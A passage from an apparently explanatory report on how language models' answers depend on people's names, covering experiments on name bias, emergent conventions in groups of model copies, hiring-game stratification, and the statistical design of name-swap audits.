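| Michael | (0.2, −1.4) | −1 | 1 |
| Liam | (−1.4, −0.2) | −1 | −1 |

Each coordinate mixes gender and age, but a later layer can recover either attribute by multiplying each coordinate by a fixed number and adding the results. Suppose someone asks whether each person is likely to attend a 20th school reunion, and the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no" equals half the name's position on the age direction. The difference is 0.5 for Jennifer and −0.5 for Ava, so at a temperature of one, the probability of "yes" is 0.62 for Jennifer and 0.38 for Ava. Michael gets the same probability as Jennifer, and Liam the same as Ava.

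This calculation uses only the name's position on the age direction, so any name in the same position leads to the same answer, even if the training text never mentioned anyone with that name at a reunion. Methods that edit a model's activations to remove an attribute are based on the same idea.

Nayeem and Rafiei provide some evidence that a model's choice can depend on where a name lies along a direction in the model's activations. They computed directions for task concepts such as competence by comparing the activations for opposed adjectives. They then pushed the activations of the two names in a pair in opposite directions and measured the effect on a later choice between two options. The choice shifted as expected for all 200 pairs in Qwen and Llama and for 195 in Ministral. But the directions were for concepts such as competence, not for gender or ethnicity, and the researchers changed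 the activations artificially, so the experiment does not establish that a name normally affects answers through an inferred gender or ethnicity.

Researchers can also look for the influence of such attributes in the answers alone. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) gave small, openly available models sentences with a blank, such as "_ is filling out taxes for 2025", and asked which of two first names fitted better. They drew the names from the 500 most popular for each gender in the 1980s and 2010s. Half of the pairs differed only in decade, and the other half only in gender. Each model judged 2,000 pairs for each of 30 sentences, giving 60,000 answers. The results cover five models, although the abstract mentions six.

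The order of the names had the largest effect. Depending on the model, the first name was between 2.5 and 22 times as likely to be the answer as the second. Because the researchers randomised the order, they could still estimate the other effects. All five models preferred women's names to men's names and more popular names to less popular ones. Four preferred names from the 1980s. Three preferred names more common among white Americans, while the Llama and Gemma models had a slight preference in the opposite direction, so the evidence for a general effect of race is weak. The paper is inconsistent about which versions of Llama and Gemma the researchers tested, which makes the figures for those two models less reliable than the pattern common to all five.

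Some of these preferences are reasonable. A name from the 1980s is evidence about who "just celebrated a 45th birthday". Most of the example sentences in the paper describe adults, so the general preference for older names may reflect the choice of sentences. Mistral's preference for women's names for the person who "recently got in a fight with a spouse" is harder to justify, since a fight between a husband and wife involves both a man and a woman.

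Bhetwal and colleagues saw no sign that the number of tokens in a name influenced which names the models chose, but they judged this from a graph and left token counts out of their statistical analysis. They also used only popular names, which are less likely to be split into several tokens. Their result is therefore compatible with the gaps Nayeem and Rafiei found inside the models, particularly since those gaps shrank or reversed before the models answered.

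### Labels without a history

Two labels may not be interchangeable to a model, even if it has learned nothing in particular about either. The naming game, a standard experiment on how groups come to share a word, shows why. Players meet in random pairs, and each picks a label without knowing the other's choice. They gain points if the labels match and lose points if they don't. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had copies of a language model play in groups of 24. The prompt gave each copy a record of its last five encounters but didn't mention a group.

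With ten letters as labels, groups of all four tested models settled on a single letter. The researchers then reduced the choice to Q and M. Without any record of earlier encounters, single copies of every model chose the two letters about equally often. For example, Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with pure chance. Yet groups settled on M more often than on Q. (The version with ten letters is less clear, because single copies of two of the four models already had preferences.)

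The bias came from how copies reacted to their experience. After a match, a copy of Llama 3.1 almost always repeated its letter, and after a mismatch it almost always switched. A copy that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, played M next with a probability of 0.848. If the two letters were exchanged throughout this history, a model that treated them alike would play Q with the same probability, but Llama 3.1 played it with a probability of only 0.451. The model treated the letters differently only in prompts that contained a history, so a test without one could not detect the bias. M's share was 48.7% on the second move, which is consistent with no preference, but 56.3% on the third. As M became more common, copies met it more often, and this reinforced the choice.

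Groups can come to agree even without such an asymmetry. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, explains this with a simple model in which one player says a label and another adjusts to it. If x is the listener's probability of using a label, the new probability is:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αy

Here y is 1 if the speaker used that label and 0 otherwise, and α measures how strongly the listener reacts. Suppose two players are each equally likely to say "Dog" or "Cat", and α is 0.2. If the first player happens to say "Dog", the second player's probability of saying "Dog" rises to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, so its reply is more likely to push the first player towards "Dog" as well. Saying "Cat" would have had the opposite effect. The second player treats a chance choice as evidence because it can't tell from a single word how uncertain the speaker was. If the players could share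 their exact probabilities, two players who started at 50% would stay there.

In a large group, each random choice matters less, so a slight preference can decide the outcome. Tanaka had copies of GPT-4o choose between "Dog" and "Cat". In groups of 8, each word won sometimes, but in groups of 800, "Cat" won consistently.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found the same with words for people. They extracted four models' probabilities for every possible history and used them to simulate the game in groups of different sizes. Copies of GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but "African" won more often as the group grew, until it won every time. Single copies of Llama preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". The winning word also varied between models.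 Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her", and GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his", although single copies of all four had nearly the same preferences. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that an outcome no longer counts as a norm once repeated runs always end on the same word.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that agreement in the group might merely reproduce what the models learned about coordination games in training. They showed the rules to 14 models and asked whether the situation resembled a known theory. Most of the models identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice.

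In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out that every model they asked answered that it was facing a single opponent. If each pair kept its first successful letter, different pairs would keep different letters and the group would never agree. They add that some Llama 3.1 groups switched to the other letter after everyone had agreed on one. Prior knowledge of the game could still explain why copies repeat a letter that worked. But it can't explain why groups favor M over Q, which is what matters for name bias, because the rules treat both letters alike.

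### Four invented groups

Players are expected to agree in the naming game because it rewards agreement, but an employer in a hiring game gains nothing from treating equally able groups differently. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), from Princeton and the University of Chicago, tested whether models would still treat such groups differently. They adapted an experiment that psychologists had carried out with people.

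The model advises the mayor of a fictional city whose inhabitants come from the villages of Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, one applicant from each village competes for a single job. The model recommends one of them, is told whether that person was a good fit and earns a point if so. The jobs fall into four classes, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model isn't told this.

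A short calculation shows how chance can divide the groups. Suppose an adviser estimates each group's success rate in a job as

(successes + 1) / (hires + 2)

and always recommends the group with the highest estimate. At the start, every group has an estimate of 1/2, so the adviser picks the first doctor at random, say a Tufa. There is a 90% chance that this doctor succeeds, which raises the estimate for the Tufa to 2/3. The other three groups are still at 1/2, so the next doctor is also a Tufa. After nine successes and one failure, the estimate is 10/12, or 0.83. The adviser has never tried an Aima, a Reku or a Weki as a doctor and still rates them at 0.5, although their true success rate is 0.9.

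If the first Tufa doctor fails instead, the adviser's estimate for the group drops to 1/3. The adviser turns to another group, perhaps the Aima, and stays with it if the first Aima doctor succeeds. One unlucky result has then excluded the Tufa from medicine, and the adviser won't correct the mistake because it would have to hire another Tufa doctor to learn more. The mistake doesn't lower the adviser's score either, since the Aima doctors do just as well as Tufa doctors would have done.

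Wu and colleagues measured the resulting division with a stratification index. Let p(j | g) be the share of group g's hires that fall in job class j. The index is:

SI = 2 + average over the groups g of Σⱼ p(j | g) log₂ p(j | g)

The index is 0 if every group's hires are spread evenly over the four classes, 1 if each group's hires are split equally between two classes, and 2 if each group works in only one. Random hiring gave 0.25 because 40 hires are too few for chance to spread them evenly. Human players reached 0.84. The newest model from each developer averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83. Within each family of models, newer and larger versions divided the groups more than their predecessors did, perhaps because they generalize more strongly from past results.

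Two checks suggest that the models mostly formed these preferences during the game. First, the jobs given to each group varied between runs about as much as they did between human players. On the researchers' measure of this variation, models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47. If the preferences came from the sound of the names, the same group should end up in the same jobs every time. Second, when the researchers replaced the invented groups with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and used stereotyped jobs, the variation in two models fell to between 0.14 and 0.30, because the models largely reproduced associations they already had.

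For the other check, Wu and colleagues asked models to fill single vacancies without any earlier results. Each model's 400 choices gave an index between 0.026 and 0.234, which they compared with 0.25 for random hiring, but the 0.25 is based on only 40 hires. With 400 hires spread evenly over the groups, chance alone would produce only about 0.02, so the higher values may reflect weak initial associations or groups that the model seldom chose. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest value when it answered without reasoning first. In the same condition, it also had the least variation between runs, at 0.30, and an index of 1.79 in the full game. Its strong division of the groups may therefore be partly due to associations it already had with the names. The evidence for newly formed preferences is better for the other models.

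The results of changing the game fit the explanation. When the success rate was only 10%, the adviser encountered failure more often and had more reason to try other groups, and stratification fell in most cases. Raising the temperature to 1.5 made no significant difference in three of four models. In a version about resettling refugees, most models relied less on the group when they were also given each person's age and education. Giving them hair colour and tattoo shape reduced this reliance less.

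Even when the groups really differed, the models did not reach the right conclusions. In another version, each group was best at one class of job, with success rates from 75% to 90%. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a job 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Asking the models to be fair helped somewhat, but rewarding them for variety worked much better. The model earned a bonus of 1/(1 + k) for each hire, where k is the number of people from the same group that it had already hired for that class of job. Almost all the models except Gemini then spread the groups more evenly than random hiring would have done. But when groups really do differ, the bonus also discourages correct choices.

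A preference of this kind requires a record of earlier decisions, while an association from the training text does not. It can therefore form when an employer's system remembers past hires, but not when the employer starts a new conversation for each applicant. Testing the model on single résumés beforehand would not reveal the problem.

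## How is a test for dependence on names designed?

A test can only reveal a dependence on names under the conditions it reproduces. To test a hiring system that keeps a record of past hires, for example, the researcher has to supply one. The researcher then chooses an answer to measure, picks documents and names, swaps the names, repeats the runs and analyses the results. A poor choice at any step can produce a difference that the names did not cause, or hide a real effect of the names.

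### The answer to measure

A test for dependence on names must use a question whose answer could change with the name. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, asked models to read short descriptions of patients, rate their pain from 0 to 10 and recommend a type of painkiller. In a pilot, each description included the patient's own rating. Two of the four models copied that number every time, and the other two copied it in 83% and 61% of their answers. A copied number cannot depend on the patient's name, so the researchers replaced the patient's rating with observed behaviour, such as pacing the room.

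A preference can also move from one answer to another. For *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), Facchini had models decide whether to invest in a start-up and how much. Among the founders that one DeepSeek model funded, graduates of elite universities received on average €30,435 more than others. With the model's successor, this gap fell to €9,403, but the gap in the share of founders who received any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. A test that recorded only the amounts would have shown an improvement.

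### Documents

The easiest documents to produce are templates, sentences with blanks for the name and sometimes for other words. *Bias Beyond English* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues, 2023) used templates such as "The conversation with … was …" to test software that rates how positive a text is. Filling the blanks produced thousands of counterfactual pairs in each language. In German and Spanish, the templates also had to account for grammatical gender. The researchers warn that results can depend on a template's wording and recommend testing several paraphrases.

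Real documents are closer to actual use but harder to edit. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), a study of a search system, used software to find people's names in a large collection of web text. Nearly half of the passages the software marked as persons were errors, so many of the supposed name swaps replaced something else.

A good compromise is a realistic document with a marked place for the name. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) added names to résumés that had none. Young and Matthews used six cases of their own and 50 from Q-Pain, a collection that a clinician wrote with placeholders for the patient's identity.

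### Names

To build a name pool, researchers usually start from official records. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) began with a dataset of over 136,000 first names from voter registers in six Southern US states. The researchers took the 1,000 most frequent names for each group and used a language model to turn each name into a vector. They then compared it with vectors representing the groups:

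distinctiveness = similarity to the intended group − highest similarity to any other group

The test used 200 names, made up of the 20 most distinctive men's names and the 20 most distinctive women's names for each of five ethnic groups. This selection favours names from which a model can easily infer the group, so the results may overstate the effect of more typical names.

A test also needs to control for surnames. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used 40 first names for each of eight combinations of race and gender, and gave the women and men of a racial group the same surname so that surnames could not contribute to a gender gap. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* used 100 first names per group and gave everyone the surname Williams.

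The researcher should then check what the names suggest, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did by asking people in Chicago. Facchini had GPT-4o generate 36 names and did not check them, and Young and Matthews chose their Hispanic and Asian names without such a check. If a model does not associate a name with the intended group, we learn little from a gap of zero about how it treats that group. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) checked the names they used in *AgentFairBench*. The names conveyed the intended race almost perfectly, but they also conveyed social class, one of several confounds that can distort a test's results.

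### Swapping and repeating

Each document should appear with names from every group, because a document's content usually affects the model's output far more than the name does. In Young and Matthews' six cases, differences between the cases accounted for 86% to 100% of the variation in each model's pain ratings. Comparing the ratings for Greg's broken leg and Jamal's sore back would therefore reveal little about the effect of their names.

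The gain in precision follows from the formula for the variance of a difference between two ratings a and b:

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)

Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point across cases. If the two names appear on unrelated cases, the covariance is zero and the difference between their ratings has a variance of 2. If both names appear on the same case and their ratings have a correlation of 0.95, the variance is 2 − 1.9 = 0.1, so the same precision requires a twentieth as many cases. Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, a paper on medical images, compare this advantage to that of observing the same people under every condition of an experiment.

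When there are too many names to try each on every document, the researcher should assign them at random, because a fixed schedule can tie certain names to certain documents. Suppose four pairs of names rotate through six applications, and the rotation continues where it left off in the next round. Applications 1, 3 and 5 then only ever receive pairs 1 and 3. If those applications happen to be stronger, the names in these pairs seem to do better. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports an apparent effect of −0.32, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to −0.22, that the researchers traced to a schedule with this flaw.

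The researcher also has to run each prompt several times with the same name. Some systems accept a seed, a number that fixes the random draws. Changing the seed between these runs shows how much the answer varies when the name and prompt stay the same. Using the same seed for two names removes part of the chance variation between their answers.

### Signed gap, flip rate and noise floor

Let p(d, n) be the probability of "yes" for document d with name n, estimated as the share of repeated runs that return "yes". Averaged over documents as well as names, the signed gap between two name pools A and B is:

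signed gap = mean of p(d, n) over all documents and names n in A − mean of p(d, m) over all documents and names m in B

The signed gap shows which group has the advantage, but opposite effects can cancel out, and it cannot distinguish a few large changes from many small ones. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues therefore cross-tabulated the two ratings in each pair of sentences. Their simplest German system often switched from "very positive" to "very negative" when a sentence referred to a minority. A system built on a pre-trained language model made more moderate changes, some of them in the minority's favour.

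The flip rate counts changes in either direction. If y(d, n) is the answer from a single run:

flip rate = share of documents for which y(d, n) ≠ y(d, m)

It does not show who benefits, and it includes changes that would have happened without a swap. The noise floor measures those. If a prompt returns "yes" in k of R runs, the share of pairs of runs that disagree is:

k(R − k) / [R(R − 1)/2]

If a model answers "yes" in 7 of 10 runs on a document, 21 of the 45 pairs of runs (47%) disagree. The noise floor is the average of this share over all documents.

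Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured this noise for a medical system that made six decisions about each of 16 fictional patients. With Claude Haiku 4.5, 8.7% of pairs of answers disagreed. The rate ranged from 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled drug, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Most of the noise came from borderline decisions, and Claude Haiku gave the same answer all ten times in 75 of the 96 combinations of patient and decision.

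It is tempting to conclude that names have no effect if the flip rate does not exceed the noise floor. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this is wrong. Let p and q be the probabilities of "yes" for the two names. The answers differ if one run returns "yes" and the other "no", so:

expected flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The terms 2p(1 − p) and 2q(1 − q) are the noise floors of the two names. The expected flip rate is their average plus the square of the name's effect. A difference of 10 percentage points therefore raises the expected flip rate by only 1 point, which a test could easily miss.

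A researcher can also miss a large effect by measuring the noise floor for only one name. In the earlier example, the model invites Emily Walsh with probability 0.95 and Lakisha Washington with probability 0.55. The expected flip rate is 0.95 × 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.05 = 45.5%, while the noise floor is 9.5% for Emily and 49.5% for Lakisha. If the researcher measures only Lakisha's floor, swapping the names seems to change the answer less often than repeating the prompt does, even though the invitation probabilities differ by 40 percentage points.

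Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether the changes favour one name more often than the other. If the name has no effect, each change is equally likely to favour either name, and a split at least as uneven as 16 for Emily and 4 for Lakisha has a probability of about 1.2%. This test can still miss effects that favour Emily on some documents and Lakisha on others. To detect those, the researcher needs to run each document several times with each name.

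Another option is to reduce the noise. At temperature zero, three of four models the researchers ran on their own computer always repeated their answers, but a model they used over the internet still gave inconsistent answers in 22 of 960 comparisons. Taking the majority of five answers lowered Claude Haiku's floor by 39%. However, either change alters the system under test, so the result may not apply to an employer who uses single answers at the default temperature.

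### Why names count as a sample

Suppose a model invites applicants with group A's names 62% of the time and those with group B's names 58% of the time. Within each group, the averages of individual names have a standard deviation of 3 points. With n names per group, the standard error of the gap is:

SE = 3 × √(2/n)

The standard error of the gap between groups is about 2.1 points with 4 names per group and about 0.7 with 40. A 95% confidence interval for a 4-point gap runs from roughly −1 to 9 points with 4 names, and from 2.7 to 5.3 with 40. Only the test with 40 names per group shows a clear gap, because its interval excludes zero.

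This calculation treats each name's average as exact. If each average comes from 100 independent answers, chance adds a standard deviation of about 4.9 points per name, and the standard error with 4 names rises to 4.1. With 10,000 answers per name it falls back to 2.1, and only more names can reduce it further. *Prestige over merit* (2025), a test of a model as a peer reviewer, collected 400,000 responses about named authors but used only four names for each combination of ethnicity and gender.

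A conclusion about "Black women's names" extends to names that the test did not include, so its uncertainty has to reflect how much names within the group vary. This does not apply if a researcher only wants to know how a model treats the particular names tested. In Facchini's September 2025 data for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the average investments for names of the same origin and gender had a standard deviation of €4,643, whereas chance variation between runs alone would have produced €2,677. Leaving out a single name reversed the direction of a difference between origin groups in 13 of 16 sets of runs, although only where the difference was small.

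Swapping names within a group shows how much individual names matter. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a test of models that prioritise emergency patients, replaced Keisha with Aaliyah, both Black women's names. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* also swapped names within groups, and matched them by how often they occur in a large collection of training text. If replacing Emily with Anne changes answers as often as replacing Emily with Lakisha, the model depends on names, but the flip rate, or how often answers change, is no evidence that it responds to race. A signed gap, which also records the direction of the changes, could still reveal a consistent preference for one group.

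*Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* also swapped numbers and invented strings. With only five pairs of each kind, it found no evidence that names had a larger effect than the other swaps, but could not show that the effects were equal.

### Power and multiple comparisons

The power of a test is its probability of detecting an effect of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%, for which the smallest detectable gap is approximately:

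minimum detectable difference = 2.8 × SE

The factor is 1.96 plus 0.84. A gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant at the 5% level, and if the true gap is 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, 80% of results will exceed it. In the example, the minimum detectable gap is about 5.9 points with 4 names per group and 1.9 with 40. A true gap of 4 points would usually go undetected with 4 names per group, but about 10 would be enough.

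The number of documents limits statistical power in the same way. Young and Matthews tested whether the differences in their six cases pointed in one direction more than chance would explain. Each difference can be positive or negative, so there are 2⁶ = 64 patterns. Even if all six agree, the two-sided p-value (the probability of a result this extreme by chance) is 2/64, or 0.031. That is too high to remain significant after correction for several comparisons, and collecting more answers from the models on the same six cases cannot lower it.

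Such a correction is needed because more comparisons produce more false alarms. If a researcher compares seven groups with a reference group and none really differs, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%, assuming the comparisons are independent. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by seven, the next by six, and so on. In one of Young and Matthews' comparisons, Google's Gemma 3 rated the pain of patients with Hispanic women's names higher than that of patients with White men's names. The p-value was 0.015 before correction and about 0.10 after it.

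Morla and colleagues found a less obvious version of the problem in an early draft of their own work. The draft compared the range from the highest to the lowest of six groups with the difference between two runs of the same prompt. The range was about 2.4 times as large, which they took for a substantial disparity. But the range of six random numbers is on average 2.25 times that of two, so chance alone would produce nearly all of this ratio. Yes-or-no answers have the same problem. If every applicant has a 95% chance of an interview, two runs disagree 9.5% of the time, while at least one of six runs differs from the others 26.5% of the time.

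### An audit of pain-management advice

Young and Matthews' November 2026 audit (a systematic test of a system's decisions) puts much of this into practice. Its first study used four small models that anyone can download. Each patient had one of sixteen names, two for each combination of four ethnic groups and two sexes. Each model answered six cases five times per name, with a different random seed each time, giving 480 answers per model. The researchers compared the answers for each name with those for a White man's name on the same case.

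For the decision to recommend a strong opioid, the results were:

| Model | Noise floor | Flip rate, same seed | Flip rate, different seeds | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.3% | 7.6% | 11.8% | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.7% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 4.3 points |
| Ministral 3 14B | 16.0% | 8.6% | 18.9% | 10.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.0% | 2.9% | 9.2% | 6.0 points |

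With the same seed, swapping names changed the decision no more often than repeating the same prompt did. But the repeats used different seeds, which biases that comparison towards finding no effect. When the name swaps also used different seeds, the decision changed slightly more often than in the repeats for two models and slightly less often for the other two. The rates at which groups received a strong opioid differed by at most 6.7 percentage points, and no difference was significant after correction.

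The second name per group proved useful. Gemma rated the pain of all seven other groups slightly higher than that of White men, but most of the difference came from one reference name, Greg Baker. The other groups' ratings were on average 0.133 points above his and only 0.010 above those of Todd Walsh, the other White man. If Greg Baker had been the only White man, the researchers might have reported an effect of race or sex. They did not formally test the difference between the two names, so it too could be due to chance.

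A null result supports the conclusion that names make no meaningful difference only if it excludes effects large enough to matter. In an equivalence test, the researcher sets a margin, preferably in advance, as *The Audit Decides the Verdict* did, and checks whether the whole confidence interval lies inside it. All differences in pain ratings were within Young and Matthews' margin of 1 point. For strong opioids, however, six cases were too few to exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. The minimum detectable differences in the table are smaller because their calculation treats these six cases as fixed rather than as a sample of possible cases.

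The second study covered 17 models, some with several settings, and added the 50 Q-Pain cases, with ten names per group. None of its 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. On the Q-Pain cases, all differences in pain ratings were within about a quarter of a point, and 229 of 238 differences in opioid offer rates were within 10 percentage points. Many models offered an opioid to nearly every patient, which left little room for a difference. These figures also include prompts that stated race and sex, and even the prompts with names contained pronouns.

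The audit is therefore good evidence that these models rate pain almost equally across the tested groups when they answer short, standardised prompts. For opioids, it shows only that the researchers detected no difference. The audit does not show that the models ignore names, because Gemma's pain rating changed in 13.0% of name swaps with different seeds, compared with a noise floor of 7.1%. The researchers wrote their hypotheses after seeing the first study's results, so the findings need confirmation on new cases.

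### Scoring open-ended answers

Young and Matthews restricted the models to fixed answer fields, so the answers were easy to count. To assess longer text, such as a letter or a page of advice, researchers often give it to a second model, called the judge, with a question such as "Does this discourage the applicant?" This lets them measure thousands of texts, but the judge's mistakes can distort the results.

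Let r be the true share of discouraging texts, h the share of those that the judge recognises, and f the share of other texts that it wrongly marks as discouraging. The measured share is:

measured share = r × h + (1 − r) × f

Suppose h is 0.9 and f is 0.1. If 20% of the texts for one group and 15% for another are discouraging, the measured shares are 26% and 22%. The measured gap is 4 percentage points instead of 5, even though the error rates are the same for both groups.

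If the judge's errors depend on the name, they can create a measured gap between groups where no real gap exists. Suppose 20% of the texts are discouraging in both groups, but the judge's false alarm rate is 0.15 for one group and 0.10 for the other. The measured shares are then 30% and 26%. This concern is realistic. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* tested models as judges on 211 short biographical texts. The models answered yes-or-no questions about pairs of texts that differed only in the name, and their answers reflected racial stereotypes, as the title indicates.

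Researchers can replace names and pronouns with neutral placeholders before passing a text to the judge. They can also give the judge identical texts under different names to measure its own signed gap, and the same text twice to measure its noise floor. Testing whether the judge detects discouragement also requires comparing its ratings with human ratings. The same precautions apply to a reward model used to score answers, as in Demir and colleagues' work.

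### How long a result remains valid

An audit describes a model as it was on a particular date. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission bias audits and lets them rely on the result for up to a year. Facchini tested whether results last that long by repeating the investment experiment in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026.

The experiment has a factorial design, which combines every value of each factor with every value of the others. It used 2 genders, 6 origins, 3 names for each combination of gender and origin, 2 levels of university prestige and 3 university countries. This makes 216 founders, whom each model assessed 25 times, giving 5,400 answers per model and date. Every name appears with every type of university, so differences between names cannot distort the effect of education. But each name has only one gender and one origin, so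 comparisons between origins rest on three women's and three men's names per group, however many answers the models give.

One model, GPT-4.1, was still available under the same identifier after a year, but identical prompts now produced a different overall pattern of effects (p = 0.005). For example, founders with French names had originally received 0.30 standard deviations more money than those with White American names, and this advantage had vanished. The corrected p-value for that change is below 0.001 if every answer counts as independent, but 0.13 if the names count as the sample. There is therefore good evidence that the overall pattern changed, but not that the effect of French names in particular did.

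Providers had retired two of the other three models from 2025 and withdrawn the third from the service that Facchini used. The model behind a name can also change. In October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the change in its changelog, but the model's responses did not indicate it. Facchini found that providers promised between zero and six months' notice before retiring a model, and that none of their contracts guaranteed a stable model.

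The direction of an effect may be more stable than its size. Graduates of elite universities received more money in all 16 sets of runs, across five providers, but their advantage with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks. Facchini retested each model only once at this interval, so it is unclear how much of the rise is ordinary variation. Facchini recommends that employers use a fixed version where possible, record which model gave each answer, save the exact prompts and repeat the audit whenever the provider announces a change.

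Employers who run a downloadable model themselves can avoid changes by the provider, but an audit of the same model elsewhere may not apply to their system. Young and Matthews ran a compressed version of Gemma 3 12B on their own computer and also used the model through an online service. The online version recommended the high opioid dose 23 to 25 percentage points more often. They detected no change in the differences between patient groups, but they had to test both versions to find this out.

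## What can make such a test misleading?

Even with enough names, documents and repeated runs, a researcher can draw the wrong conclusion from a name test. The names may differ in more than the group they suggest, and an effect that appears with one cue, task or language may not appear with another.

### One name, several signals

Besides race and gender, a name can suggest a person's class, age, education, religion or citizenship. The published name lists used in *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) contain examples. In one, the Black women's names include Fannie, Hattie and Minnie, which were fashionable more than a century ago. In another, the Black women's names include Fatou, which is common in West Africa, and the white men's names include Kacper and Patryk, which suggest a Polish family.

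Suppose a model ignores race but is 5 percentage points less likely to invite applicants whose names suggest little education. If 60% of the Black names in a test and 20% of the white names suggest little education, the signed gap is (0.6 − 0.2) × 5 = 2 points. Applicants with Black names are worse off, but telling the model to ignore race would not help them.

A researcher can separate these signals by having people rate each name for class, age and nationality, then choosing name pools with similar ratings. The documents can also state each applicant's education and citizenship, so the model has less to infer from the name.

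A further question is whether names measure a model's response to race at all. If they do, other cues to race should change its answers in a similar way. Psychologists call this construct validity: a test has it if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Tonneau and colleagues examined it with 14,440 questions about health, salaries and the law, such as whether to see a doctor about unexplained weight loss. They signalled the user's race in four ways:

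- a note giving the user's first name, such as Tyrone
- a note stating the user's race, gender or both
- an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a member of the group
- a translation of the question into African American Vernacular English, with standard English as the white comparison

Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2 answered with a number or with yes or no. For each question, the researchers subtracted the average answer without any cue from the average answer with the cue. They then calculated how strongly these shifts correlated across questions:

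| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same race, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same race, name and stated race | 0.84 |
| Same race, earlier conversation and other cues | 0.70 |
| Same race, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Black and white users, same kind of cue | 0.98 |

Changing the kind of cue seems to matter more than changing the race. But these correlations are hard to interpret, because both shifts in a comparison are measured from the same baseline. Suppose a model answers "yes" to each question half the time, whatever the name. If its only answer without a name happens to be "no", the averages for Black and white names are both 0.5 above the baseline. If that answer is "yes", both are 0.5 below it. Across questions, the two shifts correlate perfectly even though no name has any effect. GPT-5.2 answered each question without a cue only once, and the other models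 three times, so noise may explain part of the agreement. A constant difference between groups also leaves the correlation unchanged, so it would still be 1 if a model recommended $1,000 less to every Black user.

Comparing the answers directly is more informative. Black and white users received nearly the same answers on average when names or earlier conversations indicated their race, but often not when dialect or an explicit statement did. On identical legal questions, GPT-5.2 answered "yes" more often for Black users with some cues and less often with others.

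One likely reason is that models seldom take a name as a sign of race. When the researchers asked Llama to guess the user's race, it identified 99.4% of Black users if the prompt stated their race, but only 14.8% from dialect, 5% to 12% from names and less than 2% from earlier conversations. Its usual guess was white, so a gap near zero between names reveals little about how it treats Black users. (A name might still affect an answer without changing the model's guess.)

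The cues also differ in style. Adding an earlier conversation raised the prompt's reading level by about five school grades. In Llama's answers to health questions, each additional grade was associated with a 1.3-point lower probability of "yes", after adjusting for race. Reading level varied mainly with the kind of cue, so this estimate may include the effect of other differences between the cues.

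Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several cues, choosing ones that occur in real use, and controlling for whatever else those cues change. For a hiring system, names are an obvious choice because nearly every application has one.

### Words that people seldom write

Stating a person's race removes doubt about which race a name suggests, but it can make a sentence unusual. American writers often specify that a president is Black, but rarely that a president is white. Linguists call the category that people mention "marked" and the one they take for granted "unmarked".

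Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, inserted words for six racial groups into three sets of templates. One set describes occupations, as in "A White cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics." Models had to classify each sentence as negative, neutral or positive. For each group, the researchers calculated:

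gap = error rate for the group − average error rate over all six groups

They did this separately for sentences wrongly classified as negative and sentences wrongly classified as positive. On a template set from Amazon researchers, most models wrongly classified sentences about white people as negative more often than average, and all the models trained for the task wrongly classified them as positive less often than average. The pattern was similar, though not equally strong, on the other template sets and for models that were prompted rather than trained for the task.

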